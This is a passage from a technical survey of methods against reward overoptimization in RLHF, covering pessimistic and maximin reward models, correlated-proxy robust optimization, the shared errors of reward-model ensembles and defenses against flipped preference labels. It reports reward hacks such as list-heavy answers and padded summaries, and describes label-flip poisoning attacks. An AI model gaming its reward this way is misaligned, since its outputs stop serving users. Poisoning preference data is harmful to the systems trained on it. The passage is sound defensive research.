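Instead of training several reward models, one can train a single model and consider which others would fit the data nearly as well. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) uses the embedding $e(x,y)$, the list of numbers from which the reward model's last layer computes the score. Let $M$ be the sum of $ee^\top$ over all responses in the preference data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. $M$ is large in directions that are well represented among the embeddings of these responses.

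If the score is $\langle\phi,e(x,y)\rangle$ and the fitted weights are $\hat\phi$, a natural admissible set is the ellipsoid

$$(\phi-\hat\phi)^\top M(\phi-\hat\phi)\le B^2 .$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the inner minimum in closed form:

$$\langle\hat\phi,\bar e_\pi\rangle-B\sqrt{\bar e_\pi^\top M^{-1}\bar e_\pi},$$

where $\bar e_\pi$ is the average embedding of the policy's responses. Suppose a familiar response scores 1.0 and an unusual one scores 1.2. If their embeddings are unit vectors along directions where $M$ has entries of 100 and 4, and $B=1$, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.5. Always giving the familiar response guarantees 0.9, and always giving the unusual one guarantees 0.7.

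*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the same idea to best-of-$n$ sampling by subtracting a penalty from the learned reward. The penalty should be small for typical responses and large for atypical ones. It has to bring overrated responses down to their true reward without similarly lowering the scores of good but unusual responses.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, replace the hard boundary of the region with a price for fitting the data badly. They solve

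$$\min_r\ \max_\pi\ \bigl[V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\bigr]+\kappa L(r),$$

where $V_r(\pi)$ is the policy's expected score, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy, $L(r)$ measures how badly $r$ predicts the recorded preferences, and $\kappa$ sets the price. Subtracting the reference policy's score removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt.

If the policies are limited to rejection sampling, the inner maximum needs no policy training, because sampling with the current reward model already gives the highest score in that class. Each step generates several responses, picks the highest-scoring one, and adjusts the reward model to rate it lower relative to the reference while still predicting the human choices. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, the summaries selected by rejection sampling with the resulting reward model beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, compared with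 32.0% for the ordinary reward model.

Xu and colleagues also ran PPO on the pessimistic reward model without any KL penalty. The policy moved far from the original data and still performed as well as or better than several current methods overall. But their theorem covers only rejection sampling, so a guarantee for policies trained in other ways would need a separate proof.

### All rewards that correlate with a proxy

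Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, treat the learned reward as a proxy and admit every reward that has a correlation of $\rho$ with it on the behavior of a reference policy. Scale the proxy $\hat r$ and every admissible reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 under that policy. An admissible reward then has the form

$$r=\rho\,\hat r+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,z,$$

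where $z$ also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. The adversary chooses $z$ to be low wherever the new policy goes more often than the proxy alone would explain. The worst-case return per step is

$$\rho\,\langle d_\pi,\hat r\rangle-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(d_\pi\|d_{\text{ref}})-\langle d_\pi,\hat r\rangle^2},$$

where $\chi^2$ is the variance, under the reference policy, of the ratio $d_\pi/d_{\text{ref}}$.

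For example, suppose the reference policy gives four responses equally often, and the proxy scores two of them 1 and two of them $-1$. With $\rho=0.4$, a policy that gives each of the two high-scoring responses half the time has a worst-case true reward of 0.4. A policy that always gives the same high-scoring response has the same proxy score, but its worst-case true reward is $-0.90$, because the adversary can choose a true reward that is low for that response.

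The formula requires the policy to avoid anything the reference policy never does, because the correlation doesn't constrain rewards there. A language model gives almost every response some tiny probability, so this condition usually holds in theory, but the penalty can be enormous. If the new policy gives a particular response half the time, and the reference policy gives it with probability $10^{-12}$, the square root of $\chi^2$ is about 500,000.

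In their RLHF test, they used a model with 70 million parameters for the proxy reward and one with 8 billion for the true reward. They compared their method with an ensemble and with ORPO, an earlier method that penalizes distance from the reference policy. The worst-case values are on the standardized scale and assume $\rho=0.4$.

| Policy | True reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 15.97 | 0 |
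| Ensemble | 16.12 | below $-0.10$ |
| Maximin | 16.32 | $-0.10$ |
| ORPO | 16.51 | $-1.84$ |

The maximin method earned somewhat less true reward than ORPO but had a much better worst case. But the reference policy has a worst case of 0, since every admissible reward has a mean of 0 under it. The trained policy's worst case is below 0, so training did not find the maximin policy. The same is true in the other tasks. In traffic control, the worst case was $-268$ for the maximin method and about $-19{,}600$ for ORPO.

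Liu, Sun and Zheng chose $\rho$ by training with several values and keeping the one whose policy performed best in the worst case. The guarantee requires the true reward to have correlation $\rho$ with the proxy, and this procedure gives no evidence that it does.

### When all the reward models are wrong together

If every member of an ensemble overrates a response by at least one point, the lowest score is also at least one point too high. The true reward is then outside the admissible set, and no way of combining the scores can recover it.

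Eisenstein and colleagues show that this happens in practice. They pretrained five language models from different random seeds at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on familiar data but gave different scores to the responses that optimization produced. Scores differed more between models from different pretraining runs, which made ensembles that combined runs more useful. In best-of-$n$ summarization, averaging across pretraining runs won 90% of comparisons with the original policy, according to a larger reward model, compared with 87.3% for averaging models from one run and 85.3% for a single model. Taking the minimum score was worse overall than the other ways of combining scores.

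Even the more varied ensembles failed to stop five reward hacks. A model trained to be helpful gave about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the responses in the preference data did. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. A model trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which makes errors less likely but the summaries less useful. All members of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models give different scores near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, but extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from it.

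Adding more models of the same kind does not solve this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble removes independent errors as it grows but keeps the shared ones. If each model's error has variance 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of five models has an error variance of 0.6, and no number of models can bring it below 0.5.

One approach is to find the reward model's errors and train it to correct them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) generates responses that a reward model wrongly rates highly and adds them to its training data, which makes later policy training more stable. The method uses an ensemble of reward models to find these responses, so it can miss ones that all the models overrate. It also takes about three times as much compute as standard RLHF.

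Confidence regions are better in principle, because they penalize unfamiliar responses even if every reward model scores them highly. But the penalty depends on how well the embedding separates familiar responses from unfamiliar ones. If the reward model represents a padded summary almost the same way as a good long one, the penalty will be small.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) use information from outside the reward model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. During training, a language model reads samples of the policy's output and writes penalties for flaws that the reward model seems to encourage, and a judge applies these penalties to every response. In clinical counseling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on external benchmarks, while adding the penalties allowed longer training and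 better results. This method has no worst-case guarantee, but it can correct an error that every reward model shares if the model writing the penalties detects it. Baldo and colleagues also note that reinforcement learning for language models has moved toward verifiable rewards, leaving preference models mainly for tasks without a checkable answer.

### Deliberately flipped preferences

Poisoned labels are a shared error if all the reward models learn from the same data, as they did in the experiments by Coste and colleagues. Giving each model a separate part of the data would help only against very small attacks. Flipping 0.3% of the 46,000 comparisons in those experiments would change 138 labels, more than enough to reach all five parts. Splitting the data would also leave each model with less of it, and Coste and colleagues found that reward models trained on less data performed worse.

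A defender who knows that the attacker flipped at most $K$ labels could, in theory, include in the set of possible rewards every reward model produced by correcting up to $K$ labels. With 10,000 comparisons and exactly 100 flips, there are about $10^{242}$ possible corrections.

*Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) instead puts the admissible set around the source of the preferences. It limits how far each preference can be from the assumed one and minimizes the worst-case loss on responses from the current policy. This limit suits a source with a slight bias on every comparison, but is less suited to an attacker who completely reverses a few chosen labels.

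*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) does test deliberate attacks, but its defense does not use maximin rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. For policies that are log-linear in known features, flipping comparison $i$ changes its contribution to the training gradient by a fixed vector $\beta v_i$, where $v_i$ is the difference between the two responses' features and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The defender can therefore calculate how much damage each flip could do without knowing which labels are false. One version of the defense removes the $K$ comparisons with the largest possible effect, and another gives them less weight.

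Removing data also changes the gradient when the labels are genuine. If $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$th largest effect among $N$ comparisons, their bound on the total gradient error is

$$\frac{K s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^K s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}.$$

Without any defense, the error is at most $\sum_{j=1}^K s_{(j)}/N$, which is never larger than the bound with trimming, so we cannot conclude from these bounds that trimming is better than doing nothing. Trimming can still help if the removed comparisons would have moved the policy in much the same direction as the rest, because the first fraction then greatly overstates the harm. Yang and colleagues say that their theory does not rank the methods. In experiments on three public preference datasets, removing comparisons helped most when the attacker had concentrated on those with the largest effects.

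### Which guarantees carry over to large models

For models of any size, the basic maximin guarantee holds and the lowest score in an ensemble can be computed exactly. But developers cannot check whether the set of candidate rewards contains the true one, and training may produce a policy whose worst-case reward is well below the best achievable, as it did for Liu, Sun and Zheng.

Most of the other guarantees rely on simpler models. The confidence region in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* assumes an infinitely wide reward model. The bounds by Yang and colleagues require log-linear policies whose parameters stay in a limited region during training. When they tested other kinds of policies, they used only small ones.

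The correlation method needs the ratio $d_\pi/d_{\text{ref}}$, which Liu, Sun and Zheng estimate with a second neural network. Part of their error bound shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of samples, so halving that part takes 16 times as much data. They also suspect that the network sometimes misses rare behavior, where the penalty matters most.

Guarantees for learning from corrupted preferences depend on data coverage, as they do for other fixed datasets. According to *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, the best bounds for related offline problems with linear models grow in proportion to the corrupted share $\varepsilon$, while earlier work under weaker coverage assumptions has looser bounds that grow with $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Human comparisons cover a tiny fraction of the responses a language model could write, and optimizing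 the reward moves the policy toward responses that nobody compared.
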